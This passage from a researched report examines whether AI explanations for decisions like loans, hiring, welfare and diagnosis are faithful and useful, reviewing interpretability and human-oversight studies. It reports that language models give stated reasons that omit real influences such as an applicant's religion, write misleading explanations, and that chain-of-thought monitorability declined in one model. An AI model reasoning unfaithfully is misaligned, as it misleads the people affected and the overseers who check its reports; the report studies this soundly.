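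A smaller clinical study, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), removed steps from the chain of thought without changing the question. It reports that only about 10% of the steps individually affected the answer, and that removing steps improved the predictions about as often as it harmed them.

### Why stated reasons are still worth reading

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think that most of these tests look only for failures. They asked instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its judgement. A second model then has to predict how the first will judge a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.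 The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

```
(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the explanation has improved accuracy by 6 percentage points out of a possible 30, or 20% of the maximum gain.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, by 11% to 37% on this measure. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that a language model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

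But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five models that made the predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These results are more consistent with those on hiring and loans than they first appear. A model's explanation usually names the main factors behind its answers, which is enough to improve predictions of those answers. If an applicant's name changes 3 decisions in 100, it hardly affects how predictable the model is, so an explanation can omit it and still score well. Stated reasons are therefore most useful for getting a general idea of how the model judges cases and least useful for checking a suspicion of discrimination.

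On long problems, there is a further reason to take the chain of thought seriously. The network performs a fixed number of steps for each piece of text, so a calculation that needs more steps has to go through the written text. The reasoning is then part of the work. (This may not keep chains of thought easy to monitor, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to its predecessor's.)

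Buijsman argues that others can assess a person's reason for a decision even if it isn't what led to the decision, and this is also the best case for a language model's stated reasoning. If a model writes that a disability claimant can walk 200 metres according to his doctor's report of 3 March, the claimant can check the report. If it writes that an applicant's monthly debts of £1,400 are 40% of her income of £3,500, she can do the division. Afroogh and colleagues similarly want experts to test a system's outputs against established knowledge.

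The check has to cover the source as well as the citation, because a model could accurately quote a report that is false or about the wrong patient. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) asked language models about medical treatments and gave them clinical trial reports in which the real treatments had been replaced with made-up words or toxic substances. The models overwhelmingly accepted this evidence and answered confidently.

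A mistake in a model's explanation doesn't prove that its decision was wrong. Barez and colleagues describe models that make an error in one step and then continue with the correct figure, without noting the correction. An applicant who finds such an error has good reason to ask for a review, but the decision may stand.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for a model's reasons inside the network. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises July 2026 work by Gurnee and co-authors. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they find the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to write that word later. They can then read the activity at a given moment as a short list of words, including some that never appear in the text.

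To test whether these patterns affect the answer, the researchers swap one for another. When they asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the list before Claude answered 8. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. This shows that the pattern helped to produce the answer, which no one could have learned from the output alone.

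The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes another experiment that is closer to a real decision. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then wrote the start of its reply, giving the option it had not chosen. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. Meanwhile, the word "BUT" stood out in the internal list. A person reading only the text would have seen an ordinary argument with no sign of conflict.

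An auditor could use such methods to check whether a model registers a candidate's sex while it reads a CV, and whether suppressing this changes the recommendation. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work by Karvonen and Marks that found internal representations of demographic traits helping to cause bias in hiring. That would be stronger evidence than a chain of thought. It still isn't an explanation that an applicant or a patient could use, for several reasons:

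- The list doesn't show how the words are connected. If "debt" and "income" appear while a model reads a loan file, that doesn't tell the applicant whether her debts counted against her, or by how much.
- The method finds only concepts that have a single word or word fragment of their own. "Credit history" would at best appear as two separate words, and some lists make no sense to anyone.
- Much of the model's work bypasses these patterns. When the researchers removed the most active ones, the model still answered multiple-choice questions and judged the tone of texts about as well as before. A quick yes or no on a CV might work the same way, so a bias could leave no trace in the list.
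- Using it takes access to the network. An employer who sends CVs to a commercial model over the internet gets only text back, and the candidate doesn't even get that unless the employer passes it on.

Anthropic studied its own models, but a researcher at Google DeepMind has reproduced some of the findings on a model that anyone can download. For now, experts can use the method to work out where to look for a problem, but not to explain to a patient why a model advised against an operation.

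### What a deployer can truthfully say

If an organisation such as a bank copies the model's reasoning into its letter without other evidence, it is claiming something it doesn't know, for example that "the system refused your application because of your debts". Researchers also often treat such reasoning as reliable. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. It found that 217 of them, including 14 of 35 on medicine, depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's reasoning.

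What it can say depends on what the model did. Suppose a language model summarised a disability claimant's medical file and suggested refusing him, and a caseworker then read the file and refused the claim. The welfare office could write:

> We used an AI language model to summarise your medical file and suggest a decision. A caseworker saw the suggestion, read the file herself and made the decision. She refused your claim because your doctor's report of 3 March says you can walk 200 metres without help, and the benefit is for people who cannot walk more than 50 metres. We enclose the model's summary and the reasons it wrote. We cannot confirm that those reasons led to its suggestion.

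The office can check every sentence of this, and the claimant can dispute the parts that matter. It would be untrue if the caseworker had only glanced at the suggestion and clicked a button.

If the model decided alone, the office has no human reasons to report. It can state which documents and instructions the model received and what the model wrote. It can also run the file again with one fact changed, several times for each version because the answers vary, and report the results. For example, it could tell the claimant that the model refused his claim in 19 of 20 runs with the original file, but in only 2 of 20 when the report gave his walking distance as 40 metres. The EU's Court of Justice suggested giving this kind of information, which is true whether or not the chain of thought is faithful. The office has to keep the version of the model that made the decision available so that it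 can test that version.

Under a stricter rule, US lenders may give only reasons that relate to factors their system actually scored, but a language model that reads a whole application has no list of scored factors. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) connects the requirement for faithful reasons to the law's purpose of preventing discrimination, because a lender could otherwise name a harmless reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. The loan file where only the religion changed shows that this can happen without anyone at the bank intending it. Language models also may not be good at scoring loans. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), three small models predicted repayment with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5.

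A lender can avoid most of this by using the language model only to extract facts for a readable set of rules, which the letter can then cite. Many lenders would probably still want a language model to write the letter, and *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* shows that such a letter can be faithful to the rules and still useless. If an applicant fails one rule on income and another on credit history, a letter that mentions only her income is true, but if she found a better-paid job, she would still be refused because of her credit history. The lender's own software should therefore list every rule she failed, and an employee or a simple program should check that the letter includes them all.

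## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A lender's letter can list every rule an applicant failed and still do her no good, because she may misread it, disbelieve it or have no means of acting on it. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help people, but they don't all measure the same thing. Four outcomes matter here:

- Understanding: can people describe how the model works or, better, predict what it will do?
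- Trust: how much do people believe in the system? Researchers usually ask them in a questionnaire.
- Correct reliance: do people follow the system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong?
- Success in contesting or improving a result: does a decision subject get an error corrected, a refusal overturned or a better result next time?

People can come to trust a model more without relying on it correctly more often. In an invented example, a model gives a doctor yes-or-no advice on 100 scans and is right about 80 of them. The hospital then adds explanations that make the model seem more competent.

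| | Advice alone | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she follows | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice she rejects | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Times she agrees with the model | 80 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

The doctor now agrees with the model more often and would presumably say she trusts it more. She makes no more correct decisions than before, and she misses 16 of the model's 20 errors, up from 10. If the hospital had tested her only on the 80 scans the model got right, it would have seen her accuracy rise from 87.5% to 95%, and the explanations would have seemed to help.

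Some real studies have this flaw. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave participants only correct advice, to keep the study short, and acknowledges that wrong advice could have different effects. The improvement in accuracy could mean that participants got better at judging the advice, or just that they agreed with it more.

### Clinicians and a biased model

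*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of wrong AI advice on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. For some patients, the clinicians saw predictions from a standard AI model, and for others, predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 of the clinicians also got explanations and 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps on the patients' chest X-rays.

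| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | up 2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | down 11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | down 9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that the biased model cost, and that difference could be chance.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps explaining its predictions highlighted signs of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. This gave clinicians good grounds to reject the model's advice, but those who saw the maps did hardly better than those who saw only the prediction.

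Other people have used such maps to catch faults. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers who used heat maps and a second technique to examine models for detecting COVID-19. They found that some models relied on marks such as the letter "R" that shows which side of an X-ray is the right. But those researchers were looking for faults and could compare many images. A clinician has one patient to diagnose, and if the map highlights something odd, she can't easily tell whether the model has gone wrong or has noticed something she missed.

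The clinicians read case descriptions in an online survey, so no patient was at risk, and they might have looked more carefully on a ward. They also saw only one kind of explanation.

A smaller study had a similar result with ordinary advice. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, though the second increase could be chance. Practice should have favoured the heat map, since it always came last. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates this study as one of only eight it covers with a low risk of bias.

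### Understanding a model and missing its mistakes

Heat maps are hard to read, but even a calculation that people can follow can make them more likely to accept a model's mistakes. In a study that Stanford HAI describes, Microsoft researchers asked people to predict the prices of New York flats. Participants knew eight facts about each flat, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway, and they saw a statistical model's prediction. Some also saw how the model calculated it. When a flat was unusual, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, the people who saw the calculation were more likely to accept the model's obvious mistake.

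Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors also reported that people who saw a short, clear formula were better at predicting the model's output but caught fewer of its large errors. They suspected information overload, since someone busy following the arithmetic may not notice that the flat is unusual. This complicates Rudin's case for interpretable models. A credit officer who can read a points system may check that the points add up and overlook that the applicant is unlike the people the system was built for.

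Bansal and co-authors (2021) studied people working with an AI on tasks that each did about equally well alone, such as judging the tone of reviews or answering questions from a law school entrance exam. In some of the tasks, the team did better than either the person or the AI alone, which is possible when each catches some of the other's mistakes. Explanations did not increase this advantage. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, much as in the invented example.

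Explanations may also help and harm the same person. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026) had 200 people sort items by price with AI support, and gave some of them feature attributions. The attributions directly reduced "negative consultations", in which someone has the right answer but abandons it on the AI's advice. But they also raised people's trust in the AI's competence and shifted their sense of who was responsible, effects the researchers describe as competing with the benefit. An experiment that reported only average accuracy might miss these opposing effects.

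### Thirty-three studies together

Single experiments can mislead, and this field has produced results in both directions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them had people choose between set options with a right answer, and all compared separate groups. To put different tasks on one scale, Haag used the standardised mean difference, which is roughly

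```
(average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation
```

The standard deviation measures how much participants' scores vary. If it is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 standard deviations means 5 more correct answers in a hundred.

| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, against no AI at all | 0.52 |
| Advice with explanations, against advice alone | 0.09 |
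| Against advice alone, 17 studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Against advice alone, 4 studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 |

The 0.52 mostly reflects the advice, though someone selling an explainable system could quote it truthfully. Explanations added 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), or about one more correct answer in a hundred if the standard deviation is 10 points. In the most careful studies, the effect was 0.05 and could be zero. When Haag left out only the four weakest studies, it was 0.07, also just short of conventional significance.

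A health service that reads millions of scans might still welcome one more correct answer in a hundred, if the explanations didn't slow its radiologists down. Haag's analysis can't show whether they would, because it covers accuracy but not time or effort.

The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance, so they give a bank no good reason to prefer SHAP charts to counterfactuals. A few results also differed sharply from the rest. Removing five of them eliminated most of the variation between studies but barely changed the average, which rose from 0.09 to 0.10. So explanations probably help a good deal in some settings and do harm in others.

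Haag left out studies in which people had to predict the model's output or received explanations after the task to help them learn. Most of the explanations were post-hoc, so the result provides little evidence about interpretable models. It is still the best single estimate available of how much explanations help people who already have the AI's advice, and the estimated benefit is close to zero.

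### Which kinds help people make sense of a system?

One response is that most systems offer poor explanations. Hoffman and co-authors, in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), reviewed 34 systems, which they selected from 165 articles, and placed each at the highest of seven levels it reached:

1. features the system looked at, such as a heat map or a list of inputs;
2. examples of cases it got right;
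3. examples of cases it got wrong;
4. the rules by which it decides;
5. the reasons for its mistakes;
6. exploration, in which the user sees how the result would change if the case were different;
7. interactive adaptation, in which the user gives feedback and both she and the system improve.

At least 14 of the 34 systems reached level 3 at most, and many of those only listed or highlighted features. At least ten reached level 6. According to the review, many systems give people hints and leave them to guess the rest. A US refusal letter that gives only "length of residence" as the reason would presumably be at level 1.

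The review didn't test any users. Three of its authors read articles about the systems and scored them on a scale derived from theories of learning, which puts interaction at the top by definition. Critics of explainable AI have overstated what this supports. Afroogh and colleagues, for example, cite it as an empirical finding that interactive adaptation contributes most to users' understanding. The theory is plausible, since people generally learn more by trying things out than by being told, and research on computer tutors supports it. But the scores don't show whether a level 6 explanation leads to better decisions than a level 1 explanation.

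Some of the scores also look generous. A system that tells an applicant she would have got the loan with an income of $45,000 is at level 6 because the sentence is a counterfactual, but it doesn't let her explore by entering other incomes and seeing the results.

Experiments on users have found mixed results for counterfactuals. In one study from the review of medical imaging, 118 people without medical training saw one of three kinds of explanation, and those who saw counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) had people judge loan applications with an AI's help. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand, but counterfactuals made their judgments more accurate. A list of changed loan details takes more effort to understand than an altered X-ray, and perhaps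 that effort improved their accuracy.

### When they do help

Explanations have also clearly helped in some cases. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two experiments with people doing their own jobs. Factory workers looked for defects in electronic products, and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Adding heat maps to the AI's advice improved performance by 7.7 percentage points for the workers and 4.7 for the radiologists.

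Heat maps worked here but not for the clinicians with the biased model, probably because the inspector could look at the highlighted spot and see whether there was a scratch. When a map highlights a patient's bones, the clinician can't confirm or rule out pneumonia by looking at them.

Vasconcelos and co-authors (2023) tested this idea more directly in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the effort of accepting it. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the AI's route easy to check. Explanations that took more work to check helped less, and people checked more when they could earn more. On this account, over-reliance is often a sensible way for busy people to save effort. Mazes are an unusually favourable case, though, because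 anyone can see whether a path reaches the exit, while nobody can tell from a loan file whether the borrower will repay.

A caseworker is somewhere in between. If a model cites a sentence in a medical report as its reason for refusing a claim, she can check it in a minute, while reading the whole file might take an hour. But she may confirm that sentence and never read a later report that contradicts it, so even an explanation that is easy to check needs to cover everything that could change the result.

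Haag makes the same point more broadly using cognitive fit theory, which holds that people do better when information comes in the form their task requires. In a medical image task he cites, explanations of why the model chose one diagnosis over another took less effort and led to better performance than more elaborate kinds. In an investment task, the same type of explanation changed which facts people paid attention to and sometimes made their decisions worse. The theory would explain why no type of explanation works best overall, but so far it is better at accounting for results afterwards than at predicting which explanation will fit which task.

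When people see an AI's advice may matter as much as what the explanation says. In 2021 Buçinca and co-authors compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by having them commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. The 199 participants accepted wrong advice less often under these designs. They also liked the most effective designs least, so a hospital that chose a system based on staff preferences could well choose a less effective one.

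Defenders of explanations can therefore reply that the averages are disappointing because the explanations or the experiments were badly designed. The factory and maze results support the first claim, as does Hoffman's finding that so many systems offer only hints. The experiments do have faults too. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* found that only 19 of 73 papers used an evaluation method that any other paper in its sample had used, so most of their results are hard to compare. But among Haag's studies, the more careful ones found smaller benefits, so better experiments haven't strengthened the case for explanations so far.

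A provider that says its explanations are better designed may be right. It should be able to show results from testing them with the kind of people who will use the system, including some cases where the system's advice is wrong.

### What do people do with the reasons for a refusal?

Nearly all of these experiments put people in the position of the doctor or the credit officer. There is little evidence on whether explanations help the people subject to the decision, such as the applicant, even though the legal right to an explanation is meant for them. Most of the evidence that exists comes from studies of a related question.

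Some of the evidence concerns how fair a decision seems. Yurrita and co-authors (2023) asked 267 people to judge a loan decision made by an algorithm. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. These feelings have some value in themselves, but a bank could probably produce them with a friendly letter that contained nothing useful. The study didn't test whether anyone could use the explanation to get a mistake corrected.

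There is better evidence that people can correct errors when they see their data. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress on 1,001 people who had gone through their credit reports with a trained helper. About a quarter found a mistake that might affect their credit score. Around four in five of those who disputed something got at least one change, and about one in twenty of all participants moved to a better risk category as a result. This benefit is larger than most of what explanations have achieved for professionals. But these people had their full records and a helper, whereas a refused applicant typically has a short list of reasons.

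The closest thing to a trial of whether explanations help people succeed later is a field experiment by Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman with more than 400,000 clients of a US student lender. Clients who received messages saying they could look up their credit score went on to make slightly fewer late payments, and their scores rose slightly. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their score. The experiment didn't involve refusals, and a credit score is not a reason for a decision, but the results suggest that giving people plain information about their standing changes what at least some of them do.

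No one has yet run a trial with people who have just been refused. US law requires lenders to give reasons, so they can't withhold them from a comparison group. But a lender could randomly send each refused applicant one of two lawful letters. One would name the principal reasons, as lenders do now, and the other would add what would have changed the result. The lender could then count how many people in each group disputed an entry, applied again and got the loan. It already sends the letters and keeps the records, so the cost would be modest. Until someone runs such a trial, the CJEU's suggestion that people should learn how different data would have changed their result rests on a reasonable guess about what they will do with that information.

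## What can be demanded when no trustworthy explanation exists?

Someone who gets no explanation, or one she can't trust, can still ask how often the system is wrong, whether anyone independent has tested it, and whether an expert can repeat her result. She can also ask for a human to give reasons, hear an appeal or decide without the system. From several of these, she would learn a good deal about the system but almost nothing about her own case.

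### Error rates for people like her

Suppose a welfare office uses a tool that recommends whether to approve disability claims, and the office truthfully says the tool is right 95% of the time. Of 10,000 claims, 500 come from people with a rare illness, and the tool gets 20% of those claims wrong.

| | Claims | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the rare illness | 500 | 100 | 20% |
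| Everyone else | 9,500 | 400 | 4.2% |
| All claimants | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The 95% is little use to a claimant with the illness, because the tool is nearly five times as likely to be wrong about her as about other people. But if the tool refuses her, the chance that the refusal is wrong isn't necessarily 20%, because the 20% includes both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. Suppose 300 of the 500 are entitled to the benefit.

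- If the tool refuses 80 of those 300 and approves 20 of the 200 who aren't entitled, it refuses 260 people in all, and 31% of its refusals are wrong.
- If it refuses 10 of the 300 and approves 90 of the 200, it refuses 120 people, and 8% of its refusals are wrong.

The error rate is 20% in both cases, so she needs to know what share of the refusals in her group were wrong. If 31% were wrong, that would be a strong reason to review her claim in full, although the refusal would still be more likely right than wrong. She also belongs to other groups, such as people over 60, in which wrong refusals may be less common.

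To produce such a figure, the office has to know the right answers. It could have experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of refused claims again without seeing the tool's output. The sample may include too few people from a small group to estimate that group's error rate precisely. If it included 50 people with the illness and the tool was wrong about 10 of them, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

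Often nobody has collected the figures. In *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), Stanford HAI describes what it calls the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real use. Employers had already relied on such algorithms for years.

### Trials where people use the system

A provider's accuracy figures usually come from its own test data, and a hospital may have different scanners, patients and working habits. The hospital can run a trial on site by randomly assigning cases or staff to a group with the tool or a group without it, then comparing the final decisions. This measures how well the staff and the tool perform together, which an accuracy test of the tool can't do. But even if a trial shows that screening improved overall, a woman may still not know whether the model missed her cancer.

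Trials can also end too soon. Caseworkers may check every output in the first week and hardly any after six months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) discusses how to design experiments for this problem and searches for studies that compare people making repeated decisions with and without an algorithm's help. Even a long trial covers only one version of a system in one place, so the hospital would have to test again after a major update.

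### Audits, and the proposal to verify instead of explain

An independent auditor can find patterns that no single claimant could see, as with the paired CVs, but a pattern rarely shows which people were wronged. The auditor's findings also depend on what the organisation lets her examine, and the organisation may be paying her.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, says providers and deployers should record who justifies an assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It notes that the same public body may both justify and scrutinise an assessment, and so be checking its own work. It also cautions that agreement between versions of one model family isn't independent evidence. An auditor who checks a language model with another from the same family may therefore miss mistakes that both make.

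Afroogh and colleagues would make testing of this kind the main safeguard and give up post-hoc explanations of opaque models for the people who use them. Under their proposal, experts in the relevant field would:

- help to design the training data and give feedback while developers build the system;
- test its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes;
- certify its performance under controlled conditions;
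- keep records of its accuracy in different contexts, and challenge outputs that look wrong.

Everyone else would benefit through a "reliance-trust chain". Patients take medicines whose chemistry they don't understand because they trust their doctor and pharmacist, and they could likewise rely on AI outputs that such experts had verified.

Afroogh and colleagues reject the objection that explanations needn't be abandoned because experts could check them too. They argue that an expert who endorses an unfaithful explanation only adds her authority to a false account of the model. That is a fair point about faithfulness, but it doesn't settle whether the substitute for explanations works.

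The welfare tool might well pass a certification based on its overall accuracy of 95%. Records of its accuracy in different contexts would include the 20% figure only if someone had chosen the rare illness as one of those contexts. The proposal therefore needs a rule about who chooses the contexts, and claimants' organisations should probably have a say.

The chain of trust is also weaker outside medicine. A patient's doctor is normally on her side, but the expert who verified a bank's model may work for the bank. Radiologists can eventually learn from biopsies whether a model was right, while a bank gets no such check on its refusals. It also matters greatly whether experts check every output or only certify the system. Certification provides little evidence about any one claimant's case, while checking every output takes time and works only if experts notice mistakes, which they often don't.

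### Logs, and the Houston teachers

A log can help with an individual case. It records the data that went in, the version of the model, its settings, the output, and what staff did next. With a complete log and access to the model, an expert can run the case again and see whether the office mixed up two files or the software made a calculation error.

Starting in 2011, the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by a measure of its uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. In 2012 the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract.

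The teachers' union and individual teachers sued in 2014. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (United States District Court, Southern District of Texas, 2017), SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which did not check the scores or pay anyone else to. The district admitted that teachers couldn't reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert couldn't either, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

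The district would not have promptly corrected even a proven mistake. It had told teachers that changing one person's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change all the other teachers' scores. Judge Stephen Smith concluded that a teacher could verify her own score only with access to the data behind everyone's scores.

Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples no longer existed, so the men couldn't have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Knowing the laboratory's general methods had not been enough. Smith held that general descriptions of EVAAS likewise didn't give teachers a fair chance to find an error in their scores.

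The district replied that a score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could ignore. Smith wrote that this "beggars belief", given the district's own targets for getting rid of low-scoring teachers. The district also argued that teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but said that if a public body's secret algorithm can't meet the minimum standard of due process, the public body should drop the policy and leave the company's secrets intact.

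The teachers lost their other three claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. Smith held that the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools, and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. In the successful claim, he counted a score as accurate as long as the program had calculated it correctly from the right data. A log that let teachers repeat the calculation might have met his objection, but it would not have helped a teacher whose correctly calculated score was a poor measure of her work.

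The ruling let the due process claim go ahead but was not a final judgment, and the two sides settled in October 2017. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed not to dismiss teachers over "unverifiable" scores. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced it. The national union's account, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, says that the promise applies as long as a teacher can't independently test or challenge her score, and that the district also agreed to set up a panel that includes teachers to discuss appraisals.

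The reasoning is useful to anyone who faces a secret score, but it rests on a constitutional guarantee that binds public bodies. Most of the teachers also had contracts that gave them a legal interest in their jobs. An applicant rejected by a private employer has neither the guarantee nor such a contract.

Keeping logs has also become harder since EVAAS. An expert has to run a language model several times on the same file, and *Beyond accuracy* recommends comparing the runs on "pinned" model versions, which the provider leaves unchanged. AI agents choose their own steps and tools, so no one can list the steps in advance. Afroogh and colleagues therefore want agents to have audit trails that nobody can alter without being noticed.

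### Reasons from someone who is responsible

Górski proposes "justifiable AI" for lending. A bank that refuses a loan would justify its decision from the facts, the law and the contract, as a judge would, without explaining the model's inner workings.

A good justification commits a bank to claims that people can test without examining the model. Suppose the bank writes to an applicant, "Your debt payments take up 45% of your income, and we lend only to people for whom the figure is 40% or less." The applicant can check the 45% against her bank statements, and an auditor can check the 40% rule against the bank's records. If the bank has lent to hundreds of people above 40%, it either doesn't have that rule or didn't apply it evenly.

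A letter that says "your financial circumstances do not support this loan" commits the lender to nothing. The standard would have to rule out such letters, but Górski's description leaves open how specific the reasons must be. He does point to the EU's consumer credit directive as a legal benchmark for their content. It requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.

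The proposal fits the welfare office, which applies legal conditions, better than the bank. A lender often has no comparable rule, only a forecast that people with short credit histories default more often. If it has to justify refusals by rules, it must either adopt some and apply them to everyone or admit that it relies on a forecast about a group. Either would be better for the applicant, though adopting rules could make the bank's decisions somewhat less accurate.

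Even a specific, true justification can leave out something that influenced the decision, such as an applicant's postcode or religion. Górski accepts that stated reasons and real influences can differ, as they do with judges. If so, the letters would never reveal such a bias, and the bank also needs paired tests, which compare decisions on applications that differ only in a detail like postcode or religion.

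He also suggests that language models could write the justifications. He admits that these might only seem convincing, because the models can present false information as fact, and he is working on logical rules to constrain them. But no one is answerable for the reasons in a justification unless an employee checks it and has the power to change the decision.

### When the reviewer only confirms the output

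A person's reasons for a decision lose most of their value if the person just agrees with the machine. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, where 528 people picked candidates for 16 jobs with advice from simulated language models that had different degrees of racial bias. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). With no advice or neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice was moderately biased, they favoured whichever group the AI favoured, and when it was severely biased, they resisted only slightly.

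TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that people followed the AI's preference up to 90% of the time. Even those who rated the AI as poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some of the severe conditions.

These participants weren't necessarily careless, because neither choice is a mistake when two candidates are equally qualified. A reviewer who looks at one pair at a time therefore has nothing to correct. The bias appears only when someone counts the choices across many pairs, so case-by-case review is the wrong way for an employer to prevent discrimination.

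Professionals did no better in a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's research centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 1,411 personnel and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Some had help from a "fair" system that ignored sex and nationality. Others had help from a system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

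The researchers told users of the second system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic counted, so users could see that the system gave men extra marks for being male. The professionals followed this system as readily as the fair one. They had tended to prefer women when working without AI, but preferred men when using the biased system.

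Yet they often didn't follow the advice. Even when the system graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than people without the advice, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their participants as averse to algorithms, which is nearly the opposite of the first experiment's result. But the AI's bias affected the final decisions in both experiments, so a reviewer who often overrides a system isn't necessarily correcting its bias.

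In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out. A bank could provide that guidance, along with feedback on the loans it made.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes older evidence for the same conclusion, a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided pretrial cases with or without a risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity. The EU's AI Act calls for human overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but awareness alone gives little protection against it.

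It is unclear how far these results apply to real offices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or offers theory without data. A caseworker who signs a refusal and may have to defend it at a hearing could be more careful than someone in an online experiment, but she could also be more hurried. If she has 60 files to review in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each, and a disability file can take an hour to read.

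The reviewer also sees only the files that reach her. An office might send her only the cases in which the tool's confidence seems low, so that high-confidence mistakes go to the claimant unreviewed. *Beyond accuracy* stresses that oversight depends on this routing as well as on competent reviewers. It also says that the scores in its routing experiment were not validated measures of the model's confidence in its final answer.

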